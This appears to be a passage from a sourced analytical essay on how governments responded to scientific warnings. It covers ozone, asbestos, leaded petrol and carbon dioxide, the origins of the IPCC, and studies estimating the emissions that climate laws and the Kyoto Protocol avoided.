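The ozone layer is also now expected to recover later than once projected. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* compares two official projections of when ozone-destroying chlorine will return to its pre-1980 level. A 2006 report gave 2049, and the 2022 report gave 2066. Part of the change comes from better models and part from unexpected emissions.

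One cause is an exemption in the treaty that still lets factories make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. Production grew instead. Air measurements show that 3 to 4 per cent escapes, which is likely to delay recovery by about seven years, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* gives a range of 6 to 11 years for the middle latitudes.

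By measuring the air, scientists have also detected emissions that the rules should have prevented and that were missing from official returns. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* examines a rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one of the main CFCs. The effect on ozone had been small, but in the model, continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay Antarctic recovery by well over a decade. At Kigali, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

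### Why ozone was easier

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could negotiate with these firms and check what they produced. In 1972 world production of the two main CFCs was about 0.8 million tonnes. That year, burning fossil fuels released some 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 20,000 times as much, from nearly every power station, vehicle and furnace in the world. Households could easily switch from spray cans to pumps or roll-on deodorants, but replacing coal and oil meant rebuilding most of the energy supply.

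Not all of the substitutes were ready, though. DuPont had largely stopped looking for new refrigerants in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it seemed likely again. So substitutes became available partly because governments were willing to act. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, do not damage the ozone layer but do trap heat, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce those as well. Developing countries also needed money to make the changes. At the 2026 meeting, members agreed on a fund of $695 million for the next three years, of which $335 million was carried over.

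Ozone is also an unusually clear case of cause and effect, because hardly anyone had a reason to give up CFCs apart from the warning. Governments have many other reasons to save oil or close a dirty power station. Ozone is therefore a useful example of heeding a warning, but a poor standard for how fast governments should act. If they took longer over carbon dioxide, that is partly because the task was harder. Governments that tried hard but barely reduced the danger would deserve sympathy, but they would not have heeded the warning in full. The same caution applies to using the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI.

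### Whether thirty years is long

The asbestos case better shows how slow a response can be. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of British factories, wrote in a book published in 1934, after his death, that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed". Gee and Greenberg quote him at the start of their history, *Asbestos*. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, 65 years after Legge's book and 101 years after Deane's report.

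Their history is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies covering 1896 to 2000. The agency concludes that regulators often ignored early warnings, and sometimes even "loud and late" ones. It also says that some of the costly consequences could not have been foreseen, and that regulators must weigh the cost of restricting useful inventions. A second volume includes case studies of leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco.

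The table counts from a prominent early warning to the first binding limits, and then to a ban or near-complete phase-out.

| Danger | Warning | First binding limits | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, international | 1974 | 1987 (13 years) | 1996, industrialised countries (22 years) |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 (33 years) | 1999 (101 years) |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1973 (48 years) | 1996, road vehicles (71 years) |
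| Carbon dioxide, international | 1965 | 1997, industrialised countries (32 years) | None |

The Kyoto Protocol set the first binding limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The IPCC was founded nine years earlier, but comparing its date with the others would be misleading because it did not require anyone to act.

Thirty years is not unusually long compared with the delays in the European Environment Agency's cases. Governments took almost exactly as long to limit carbon dioxide as Britain took to regulate asbestos dust. But the agency chose many of the cases because the response had gone badly, and a collection of late responses will make almost any delay look normal. The collection also leaves out most of the warnings that turned out to be false, which regulators at the time could not always tell from the true ones.

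The asbestos case also shows how much harm can follow the first limits. Britain's 1931 regulations came 33 years after the first warning, but they left out most of the people who handled asbestos, and Britain took another 68 years to ban it. In May 2000 a court awarded £1.15 million to the family of a British surgeon who died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Gee and Greenberg trace his illness to damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the hospital where he worked. The disease usually appears decades after exposure, so people go on dying long after a ban. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, a review on a campaign group's website, puts the toll of asbestos disease in six West European countries at 500,000 deaths by 2029.

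## Why governments created the IPCC

Whether the IPCC was a response to the scientists' warning depends partly on what the officials who designed it wanted. Some of them worked for the U.S. government, which had been collecting reports on carbon dioxide for more than twenty years.

### The carbon dioxide appendix of 1965

Carbon dioxide was one of eleven special subjects in the pollution study by the President's Science Advisory Committee, alongside sewers, farm waste and pest control. The White House knew of the subject before it had the report. On 30 July 1965, according to DeSmog (2024), Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, wrote to the president's chief domestic adviser, Joseph Califano, that a group was studying the gas's greenhouse effect. No new discovery had prompted the work. Hudson's *60 years ago today* quotes the scholars David Hart and David Victor, who concluded that Revelle,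 the group's chairman, had used an unrelated opportunity to present the science to policymakers.

The group first estimated how much carbon dioxide people would add to the air. If they kept burning fuel at the 1959 rate until 2000, the total released since 1860 would reach 28 per cent of the amount in the air in 1950. If fuel use grew by 5 per cent a year, its recent rate, the total would be close to 60 per cent. Assuming half of the gas stayed in the air, atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise by 14 to 30 per cent. The group settled on 25 per cent, which fitted a United Nations forecast of energy demand. Burning all the recoverable fuel, which might take only 150 years, would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by nearly 170 per cent.

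To estimate the warming, the group used a calculation by the meteorologist Fritz Möller. With 25 per cent more carbon dioxide, the surface would warm by 0.6°C if the amount of water vapour in the air stayed the same, and by 4°C if it increased with the temperature. A doubling would have about three times the effect. The group thought these figures were probably too high, because Möller had left out the heat that rising air and evaporating water carry upwards. They were right to doubt the upper figure, which implies 12°C for a doubling, four times Charney's later estimate.

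"Even today, we cannot make a useful prediction," Revelle and his colleagues wrote about the size and nature of the effects on climate. The world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40 per cent of the increase in carbon dioxide from fuel had come in those years. They also rejected the idea that the Antarctic ice might melt catastrophically fast, because it would last 400 years even if half of all the extra heat went into melting it. They expected computer models to produce useful predictions within two or three years, which made it seem that waiting would do little harm.

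They asked for several more decades of measurements and a thorough study of ways to deliberately change the climate in the opposite direction. They estimated that partly covering a square mile of ocean with floating reflective particles might cost perhaps $100, and that changing the Earth's reflectivity by 1 per cent might cost about $500 million a year. That would be enough to treat some 5 million square miles, an area larger than the United States. They thought this cost did "not seem excessive". They did not consider how the particles would affect fish, or who would have the right to spread them. They also wanted research on altering high clouds, which tend to warm the surface.

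Nobody in the group proposed burning less fuel, although their own table showed that carbon dioxide would increase about half as much by 2000 with no growth in fuel use as with fast growth. The group treated this as the low end of a forecast, though governments could also have chosen to aim for it. The wider report did suggest special taxes on polluters, as Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes. But the one paragraph on carbon dioxide in the main text, which Hudson reproduces, mentions only deliberate offsetting. An American president might have left the matter alone because the same paragraph said the changes in climate would not be controllable "through local or even national efforts".

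An official who read only that paragraph would have come away with the wrong number. It predicts 25 per cent more carbon dioxide in 2000 "than at present", while the appendix measures the increase from the nineteenth century. Carbon dioxide passed 25 per cent above a pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million in 1988, according to Bunk's *This Whole Thing Really Snuck Up On Us*, but did not pass 25 per cent above its 1965 level until the middle of the 2010s.

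### What Washington did with the reports

Newspapers covered the report extensively, but their language was less careful than the report's. One New Jersey paper told its readers that their children "could choke in a world of stifling heat and violent storms". Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, told its members that the report would "fan emotions, raise fears, and bring demands for action" (Loetscher's 2022 dissertation, *A History of Unsustainability*).

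There were few such demands in Washington. Johnson asked his departments to consider the report's recommendations, but in his published statement he gave the highest priority to training more scientists and engineers and did not mention carbon dioxide. Hart and Victor found that the report made little impression on policymakers. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the build-up needed close watching but gave no cause for dire warnings. In February 1965, nine months before the report came out, Johnson had sent Congress a message that Loetscher cites as a sign that he took the report's warnings seriously. Given its date, the message is better evidence that Revelle, or someone who had listened to him, already had access to the president's speechwriters.

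In 1973 President Richard Nixon abolished the committee that had issued the warning, together with the White House science office. For three years the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, also acted as the president's science adviser. Nixon had fallen out with the committee's members over a supersonic airliner, missile defence and the Vietnam War. Carbon dioxide had no part in the quarrel, but the government lost the advisers most likely to raise it again.

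The next major report came from the National Academy in 1977, and Revelle again chaired the panel. In an early draft, the title included the question "Outer Limits to Growth?", and the outline ended with an action plan. A year later the plan had become a chapter on policy, which Revelle was to write. The published report has no such chapter, and Loetscher found nothing in Revelle's papers to explain why. In the opening chapter, *Overview and Recommendations*, the panel gave its scientific judgement that carbon dioxide seemed more capable than anything else it had considered of upsetting the world's climate in the coming centuries.

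President Jimmy Carter's government responded with more research. Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, with an office for carbon dioxide research, and passed the National Climate Program Act in 1978. Carter was also dealing with an oil crisis and encouraged companies to produce more oil at home.

In 1983 the US government received two reports with different advice. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) describe the Academy's *Changing Climate* as a thorough assessment that did not recommend immediate changes to the American energy programme. They were responding to Naomi Oreskes and two other historians, who had judged the report more harshly. In the other report, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of potentially catastrophic consequences. They argued that a move away from fossil fuels could be slower, and therefore cheaper, if governments adopted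 new energy policies at once. Loetscher argues that President Ronald Reagan's officials used the apparent disagreement between the reports to justify delay.

Her broader claim is that successive administrations ignored the facts and refused to act. This is too hard on Johnson, whose advisers had told him they could not make a useful prediction and had asked mainly for measurements. The claim fits the 1980s better. By then Charney's report had supported the forecast, and the government's staff had explained why waiting would be expensive. Over two decades the government had paid for study after study and created offices to carry them out, but had not limited carbon dioxide.

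### From six advisers to an intergovernmental panel

The experts who met at Villach in 1985 attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They predicted an unprecedented rise in temperature and proposed a small task force that might prepare the way for a global treaty. The proposal suited Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who had just helped bring about the Vienna Convention on ozone and wanted to repeat the success. He wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act.

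Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces two sets of events that began with Tolba's efforts. One began in July 1986, when the Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and each nominated two experts to it. Bolin, a member, later said the group had "no money and no muscle". It had no budget or specific mandate, and it did not have to report even to the governing bodies of the three organisations.

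One of the six, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops, at Villach in September 1987 and at Bellagio in Italy that November. Many of the participants wanted strong action and proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C a decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres a decade. A conference in Toronto in June 1988 called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Agrawala doubts that science could supply general limits of this kind, and thinks it was not for scientists to decide how much warming society should tolerate.

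Meanwhile, a joint climate policy board of American agencies was discussing Tolba's letter. Most of the agencies did not want to start negotiating a treaty. The Department of Energy objected to relying on the Villach report because "it was not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects the department also had a less principled motive. It had its own assessment under way, had competed with the Villach organisers for some of the same scientists, and had tried with little success to promote its work at the 1985 meeting.

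The agencies compromised on what they called an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. Each of them could find something in it.

| Part of the US government | Position on a climate treaty | What the proposal offered |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Rejected the Villach report as grounds for one | A role for official experts |
| White House | Thought the evidence too weak for costly action | Time, while experts studied the problem further |
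| EPA and State Department | Supported the idea, but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first | Wider participation, which would make a treaty more feasible |

The American position influenced a resolution that the World Meteorological Organization's congress passed in May 1987. The organisation's Executive Council then asked its secretary-general to set up the mechanism together with the Environment Programme. Agrawala dates this request to early June, while *Origin and Design* gives May. In March 1988 the secretary-general invited governments to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change", which first met that November.

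The Executive Council made its request months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto. The very hot American summer of 1988 came later still. These events may have made governments more interested in the panel, but they cannot explain the decision to create it. This contradicts a popular account, given in 1989 by Michael Oppenheimer, an atmospheric scientist who took part in the 1987 workshops, that Bellagio led to Toronto and Toronto to the IPCC.

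### The case for credibility

One explanation is that governments would not act on an assessment they had no part in. In the mid-1980s, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that yet another assessment was worth the effort. Bolin told him that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". *Origin and Design* treats this need for credibility as an important motive for an international assessment.

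The argument is stronger for carbon dioxide than for CFCs. Agrawala thinks the science of climate change was at least as solid by 1985 as the science of ozone had been when governments agreed the Vienna Convention. On that basis, governments could have signed a bare framework treaty straight away. But a serious response to climate change would affect most economies, so it needed the support of governments in both rich and poor countries, and the scientists at Villach came mostly from rich countries. A group of influential governments had favoured an ozone treaty before those negotiations began, but no such group existed for the climate in 1985.

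Credibility explains why governments needed to take part, but it explains less well who designed the panel. A few people in American agencies and the two sponsoring organisations mainly designed it, and the developing countries whose trust Bolin was worried about do not seem to have had much say at that stage. One small country, Malta, did influence the panel's tasks. It introduced a draft resolution at the United Nations General Assembly asking the panel to consider policy responses and elements of a possible treaty, and the panel's first session gave that work to one of three working groups.

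### The case for control and delay

The other explanation begins with the American compromise. The United States emitted more greenhouse gases and paid more towards the United Nations than any other country. According to Agrawala, the compromise ruled out immediate action and gave the Reagan administration a chance to "buy time". American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from running climate negotiations as he had run the ozone negotiations, when he alienated some of the United States' Latin American allies. Making the World Meteorological Organization a joint sponsor would limit his influence.

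In their 1995 history, a main source for the dispute between the agencies, Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak show how divided the US government was. Hecht worked at the National Climate Program Office and helped draft an early proposal for the panel, so he is well informed but hardly detached. *Origin and Design* reports Peter Haas and David McCabe's argument that the United States probably wanted an intergovernmental panel to gain more control over any decision to limit emissions. An American official chaired the working group on responses, and Haas and McCabe say the United States used the position to show that its domestic efforts were effective and that nothing more was urgently needed.

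A participant's memory also supports this view. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer recalls that Bill Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him a few years later that the activist scientists around the advisory group had played a significant role in the American decision to support the panel. Oppenheimer adds that the government saw the IPCC partly as a way to keep these activists from controlling the policy agenda. He suspects that officials expected most scientists to take years to reach a conclusion, and then to express it obscurely.

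This testimony is useful, but it is one man's account of a letter about the importance of his own group, and the part about slow and obscure scientists is a guess. The timing is also a problem, because the workshops came after the 1987 resolution. Even so, officials may have distrusted the advisory group from its start in 1986, and Agrawala lists American dissatisfaction with it among the causes of the IPCC. The workshops and the Toronto conference could then have strengthened American support for the panel in 1988, while officials were still deciding what it would do.

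Some features of the panel came from what its designers already knew rather than from a strategy. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist who helped Hecht with the early proposal, had worked with an intergovernmental panel for a weather experiment in the 1970s and suggested something similar. The World Meteorological Organization was itself an association of national weather services. N. Sundararaman, a member of its staff, had started his career on a broad American study of climate impacts and pressed for the same breadth in the new panel.

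Even so, the desire for control better explains why the United States proposed an intergovernmental panel. The need for credibility helps to explain why other governments accepted it, though American influence also mattered. The White House saw the panel as a way to delay a treaty, but the EPA and the State Department supported it because they hoped it would lead to one.

### The 1990 assessment and the 1992 treaty

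The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, within two years of its first meeting. If the White House had hoped for a delay of many years, it did not get one. According to Oppenheimer, the assessment stated clearly that human activity was likely to cause unprecedented warming, and the American government "must have been quite surprised". He considers the 1992 climate convention an unintended result of American support for the panel.

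Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for that treaty, gave much of the credit to the panel's intergovernmental status, which the Americans had insisted on. He told Agrawala that it had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. *Origin and Design* suggests that even the American-chaired working group may have helped, by giving governments somewhere to argue about policy before formal talks began and so protecting the scientists from some of the political pressure.

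The panel therefore delayed a framework treaty by only about seven years at most, even if governments could have signed one right after Villach. Hardly any government was pushing for a treaty in 1985, so the delay was probably shorter, and the panel may even have brought the treaty forward.

The United States was more successful at weakening the results than at delaying them. Loetscher argues that its delegation softened the conclusions of the 1990 assessment. This is compatible with Oppenheimer's account, since a report can be milder than its authors wanted and still clearer than the US government expected. President George H. W. Bush's negotiators then opposed mandatory targets and timetables for cutting emissions, and the final treaty had none. As the largest emitter, the United States could have resisted binding limits even without the IPCC.

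Some of the IPCC's founders may have wanted it as a way of stalling, even though it worked badly for that purpose. People often fail to get what they want from a committee, particularly when they fill it with experts and ask for a report. What followed is evidence that a panel can do more than stall, even if some of its founders wanted it for that reason.

### What the motives imply about heeding

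Governments created the IPCC in response to the warning from Villach. That meeting led to Tolba's letter, which led to the American proposal. Officials who wanted to stall were responding to the warning as much as those who wanted a treaty. The link to the 1965 report is much weaker. Johnson's advisers had asked for research, and over the next twenty years research persuaded the experts who met at Villach. Nobody proposed an intergovernmental panel because of the 1965 report, let alone Revelle and Suess's paper.

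The White House supported the panel partly because it did not think the evidence justified action. The creation of the IPCC is therefore poor evidence that the American government believed the scientists, though it is better evidence that the government could no longer ignore them.

Governments could have created the panel for bad reasons in 1988 and still heeded the warning afterwards. A government that cut its emissions sharply because of the 1990 assessment would have heeded it, whatever the White House had wanted from the panel. If the panel had made no difference to emissions, the warning would have gone unheeded even if everyone involved had been as sincere as Bolin.

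## Emissions since 1988 and what they would otherwise have been

Fossil emissions, meaning the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas and from making cement, rose from 21.7 billion tonnes in 1988 to 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, an increase of more than three-quarters. Emissions might have risen even faster if governments had done nothing about the climate, so the increase alone doesn't prove that creating the IPCC achieved nothing.

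### The record

| Year | Fossil emissions (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 8.1 | about 315 (in 1958) |
| 1988 | 21.7 | about 351 |
| 1990 | 22.5 | about 354 |
| 2015 | 34.7 | about 400 |
| 2025 | 38.4 | 425.5 |
| 2026 (projected) | 38.2 | 427.7 |

The emissions up to 2015 come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), which contains yearly estimates by the Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists. These figures do not subtract the small amount of carbon dioxide that cement absorbs as it ages. The 2025 figure is from Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The Project revises the whole series each year, and its latest edition raised past emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel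 CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The table therefore slightly exaggerates the growth between 2015 and 2025.

One can calculate the concentrations up to 2015 by starting from the 2024 level of 422.8 parts per million and subtracting each year's growth. The last two rows are based on *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that gives the level for 2026 and a rise of 2.2 parts per million over the year.

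The same data show how much of all fossil carbon dioxide people emitted after the IPCC existed. Measured as tonnes of carbon, emissions came to 208.0 billion from 1750 to 1988 and 296.7 billion from 1989 to 2024:

296.7 ÷ (208.0 + 296.7) = 58.8 per cent

Adding 2025 and 2026 raises the share to about 60 per cent. Cumulative emissions had reached 76.9 billion tonnes by the end of 1957, so about 85 per cent of the emissions up to 2024 came after Revelle and Suess's paper.

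These shares are weak evidence about the IPCC, because when something grows by a few per cent every year, most of the total falls in the last few decades. In 1988, about 70 per cent of all fossil emissions up to that point had come in the 38 years since 1950. The 38 years since 1988 account for 60 per cent of the total to date, so growth has slowed.

Growth in fossil emissions had already slowed before the IPCC was founded in 1988. Emissions grew by about 4.7 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, about 1.7 per cent a year from the first oil crisis in 1973 to 1988, and about 1.5 per cent a year from 1988 to 2026. Judging by these figures alone, the oil crisis is much more likely than the founding of the IPCC to have changed the course of emissions.

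Emissions growth has sped up and then slowed since 1988, which the average for the whole period doesn't show. Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) puts the peak growth rate at around 3 per cent a year in the 2000s, when China was industrialising fast. Over the past decade, growth averaged 0.9 per cent a year, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). Most of the argument about whether climate policy works is about this slowdown.

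### The fall in 2026

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026) projected a fall of 0.4 per cent in fossil carbon dioxide emissions for the year. The estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so these emissions may not have fallen at all. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use released more carbon dioxide than in 2025, partly because El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, had dried out South-East Asia. Total emissions, including those from land use, rose from 42.8 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

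CSIRO reports that 40 countries significantly reduced their fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. The 40 produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. They show that a country can get richer while emitting less, but not why these countries did. The count also excludes emissions from making the goods they import.

The researchers attribute the fall to the spread of clean energy and the war in Iran, and only the first could be a response to the climate warnings. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for oil from the Gulf, and the price of oil soared. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, argues in Boston 25 News' *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops* (2026) that the war was the main cause. If clean energy had been responsible, he says, oil emissions would have risen slowly to a peak and then slowly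 declined. Instead, they were rising and suddenly dropped by about 2 per cent.

CSIRO's figures allow a rough division between the two causes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles avoided about 0.5 billion tonnes more in 2026 than in 2025, which offset about two-thirds of the growth that rising energy demand would have caused. Emissions would therefore have grown by about 0.75 billion tonnes without this extra clean energy, and by about 0.25 billion with it. They actually fell by about 0.15 billion, so another cause, most likely the oil shock, must have removed the other 0.4 billion tonnes.

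A forecast made before the war gives a similar answer. In December 2025, Carbon Pulse's *Global energy sector CO2 emissions to rise 0.5% in 2026* (2025) reported a research group's forecast that oil and gas use would keep growing. The difference between the forecast rise of 0.5 per cent and the projected fall of 0.4 per cent is about 0.35 billion tonnes. The two methods' results are closer than their reliability justifies. The same forecasters expected coal demand to fall in 2026, but emissions from coal rose by 0.6 per cent.

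Emissions would probably have risen without the war, so the fall is not evidence that the warnings were heeded. Some of the smaller changes within it are not evidence of this either. American emissions, for example, fell by 1.3 per cent mainly because coal use had jumped the year before, when gas was expensive and the weather was cold.

The half billion tonnes that clean energy avoided is a better candidate for an effect of the warning, though people would have avoided some of it anyway. China accounts for about half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid, and its government also wants to sell solar panels and import less oil.

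The two causes also worked together. Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that China used 9 per cent less oil in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 16 per cent less for transport. He names electric vehicles and public transport as key factors. A driver who can charge a car or catch a train can more easily stop buying petrol when the price jumps. Part of the saving that seems due to the war therefore depended on electric vehicles and public transport that governments had supported earlier, perhaps partly for the climate.

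Past shocks give little reason to expect the fall to last. Fossil emissions fell by 3.3 per cent when the Soviet Union broke up, by 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and by 5.7 per cent in the pandemic of 2020, and each time they later reached new highs. Corinne Le Quéré, another of the researchers, expects a rebound once the tension over oil ends, but Niklas Höhne, of Germany's NewClimate Institute, thinks the global peak is near or already here because the switch to electric vehicles is permanent. Figures from before the war give his view some support, since power stations burning fossil fuels generated 0.2 per cent less electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. One such year doesn't show that emissions have peaked, but a decline that began without an oil crisis would be much better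 evidence that the warnings were heeded than one that began during a crisis.

### How to estimate emissions that never happened

The simplest way to estimate a policy's effect is to extend an old trend and subtract actual emissions, but the result depends almost entirely on the trend chosen. Charney and colleagues considered growth in fuel use of 4 per cent and of 2 per cent a year. Starting from 19.4 billion tonnes in 1979, fossil emissions would have reached about 122 billion tonnes by 2026 at 4 per cent growth, and about 49 billion at 2 per cent. By this method, the world avoided either 84 billion tonnes or 11 billion in that year. Neither number measures the effect of climate policy, because expensive oil, slower economic growth and more efficient engines would have reduced emissions anyway.

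A more careful estimate adds up the emissions avoided by clean equipment, though it too depends on which equipment the researchers assume was never built. Kizhakedath, in *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025*, a trade-press report on figures from the International Energy Agency, writes that solar panels, reactors, electric vehicles and other equipment installed since 2019 avoided about 7 per cent of the world's fossil fuel use in 2025. The amounts of coal, gas and oil he lists would have emitted roughly 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in the same year. A number that large makes sense only if it includes dams and reactors that were already decades old.

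Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. The larger one is based on a world in which clean power stations vanished and people burned fuel instead. It doesn't measure the effect of the climate warning, because engineers were building dams long before anyone worried about carbon dioxide, and France built its reactors to save oil.

For the effect of a particular policy, most economists compare countries that adopted it with countries that did not. In its simplest form the method is a subtraction:

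effect = change in countries with the policy − change in similar countries without it

Suppose emissions fall by 10 per cent in countries that introduce a carbon tax and by 4 per cent in similar countries over the same years. The estimated effect of the tax is the difference, 6 percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide recession.

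Comparing countries with and without a climate policy can mislead if the two groups were never alike. A government that already expects its coal mines to close can easily pass a law against coal, and closures that would have happened anyway are then attributed to the law. The policy may also change emissions in the comparison countries. If a steelworks moves abroad to escape a carbon tax, emissions fall in one group and rise in the other. The move is then counted twice in the tax's favour, even though total emissions have not fallen. If the tax instead encourages engineers to improve a technology that other countries adopt, emissions fall in both groups and the comparison understates the tax's effect.

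The IPCC's effect is even harder to measure because its reports are available to every government at once, so no group of countries went without them. Comparing groups of countries therefore can't detect any effect the IPCC had equally on all of them.

### Climate laws and policies

The largest well-known estimate of what national laws have achieved comes from Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*. They studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and tested whether a country emitted less carbon dioxide for each unit of economic output after it passed climate laws. In simplified form, their result is:

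ln(emissions ÷ output) = country effect + year effect − 0.0078 × recent laws − 0.0179 × older laws + other factors

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as a cold climate or plentiful coal, and the year effect accounts for events that affected every country at once. By these estimates, each new law lowered emissions per unit of output by 0.78 per cent during its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. A country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about 16 per cent less for the same output than with none.

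Eskander and Fankhauser added up the effects for every country and estimated that climate laws avoided 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2016. Fossil emissions that year were about 34.7 billion tonnes. Without the laws they would have been around 40.6 billion, so the laws reduced them by about 15 per cent. Over the full 18 years, the laws avoided 38 billion tonnes, about 6 per cent of what people would otherwise have emitted.

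The method gives minor and major regulations equal weight and relies on the average. The method also makes it hard to separate laws that cause a cut in emissions from laws that merely accompany one. For example, voters who want less pollution may elect politicians who pass climate laws, and may also buy smaller cars. Many of the laws in the study concern energy efficiency and renewable power, and governments also pass such laws to save money or reduce imports. The figure of 5.9 billion tonnes is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the cuts that came from heeding the warnings, though the year effect pushes the estimate down by removing any benefit that spread to all countries together.

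In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had introduced between 1998 and 2022. They first searched each country's emissions from power stations, industry, buildings and transport for sudden drops that economic trends and comparison with other countries could not explain. They then checked which policies had started around the same time. They found 63 large drops, which averaged 19 per cent and together saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes.

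The drops usually followed several policies used together. In Britain, for example, power stations cut their emissions sharply when the government combined a carbon price with a plan to phase out coal. Bans and subsidies alone seldom produced a drop this large.

Most of the 1,500 policies therefore had no large, sudden effect. But a search for sudden drops misses gradual ones. A building code that affects only new houses may cut emissions a great deal over thirty years without causing a sudden drop. Stechemesser and colleagues' total covers only a few clear successes, so it is better read as a minimum estimate of what climate policy has done.

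The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions adds up separate studies of taxes, emissions trading and regulations, and estimates that these policies save at least 1.8 billion tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that includes other greenhouse gases according to how much they warm the Earth. The report also cites 5.9 billion tonnes for laws, a figure it accepts from Eskander and Fankhauser without independently confirming it. It concludes with medium confidence that policies avoid several billion tonnes a year.

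Together, these studies suggest that national policies have made emissions roughly 5 to 15 per cent lower than they would have been. The effect on temperature so far is small. At current rates, people emit about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in five years, which raises peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). At that rate of warming per tonne, the 38 billion tonnes that the laws avoided up to 2016 prevented about 0.02°C of warming. Another ten years at 5.9 billion tonnes a year would bring the total to about 0.05°C. These policies matter mainly for the warming they may prevent later, if countries keep and strengthen them.

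### The Kyoto Protocol and other treaties

The Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions is easier to study than the IPCC's because the protocol gave binding targets to some countries and not to others. In *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) compared similar countries with and without targets, using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. Those with targets emitted about 7 per cent less carbon dioxide.

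Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found the same 7 per cent saving in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*. Because governments with falling emissions might have been readier to accept targets, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto obligations. Joining the court shows that a government likes treaties, but should not itself affect how much coal the country burns. When they also counted the emissions from making each country's imports, the saving disappeared, because people in the committed countries were buying more goods whose production had caused emissions abroad.

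If that is right, the Protocol moved some emissions elsewhere and may have done nothing for the climate. The finding depends on trade data from 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, when China was becoming the world's main manufacturer for many reasons besides Kyoto, so it is hard to know how many of the factories would have moved anyway.

Two later studies compared each country that had a target with a weighted average of countries without targets, chosen so that its emissions had followed the same path before the treaty. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the treaty. Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, again found that emissions were reduced by about 7 per cent. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, found very little evidence of any reduction. The estimates depend heavily on which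 countries are included in the average, because few countries without targets resemble Germany or Japan.

Even the favourable figure, a 7 per cent saving in the countries that kept their targets, is less than 2 per cent of global emissions, because those countries produced roughly a quarter of the total. Any emissions that moved abroad would reduce the saving further.

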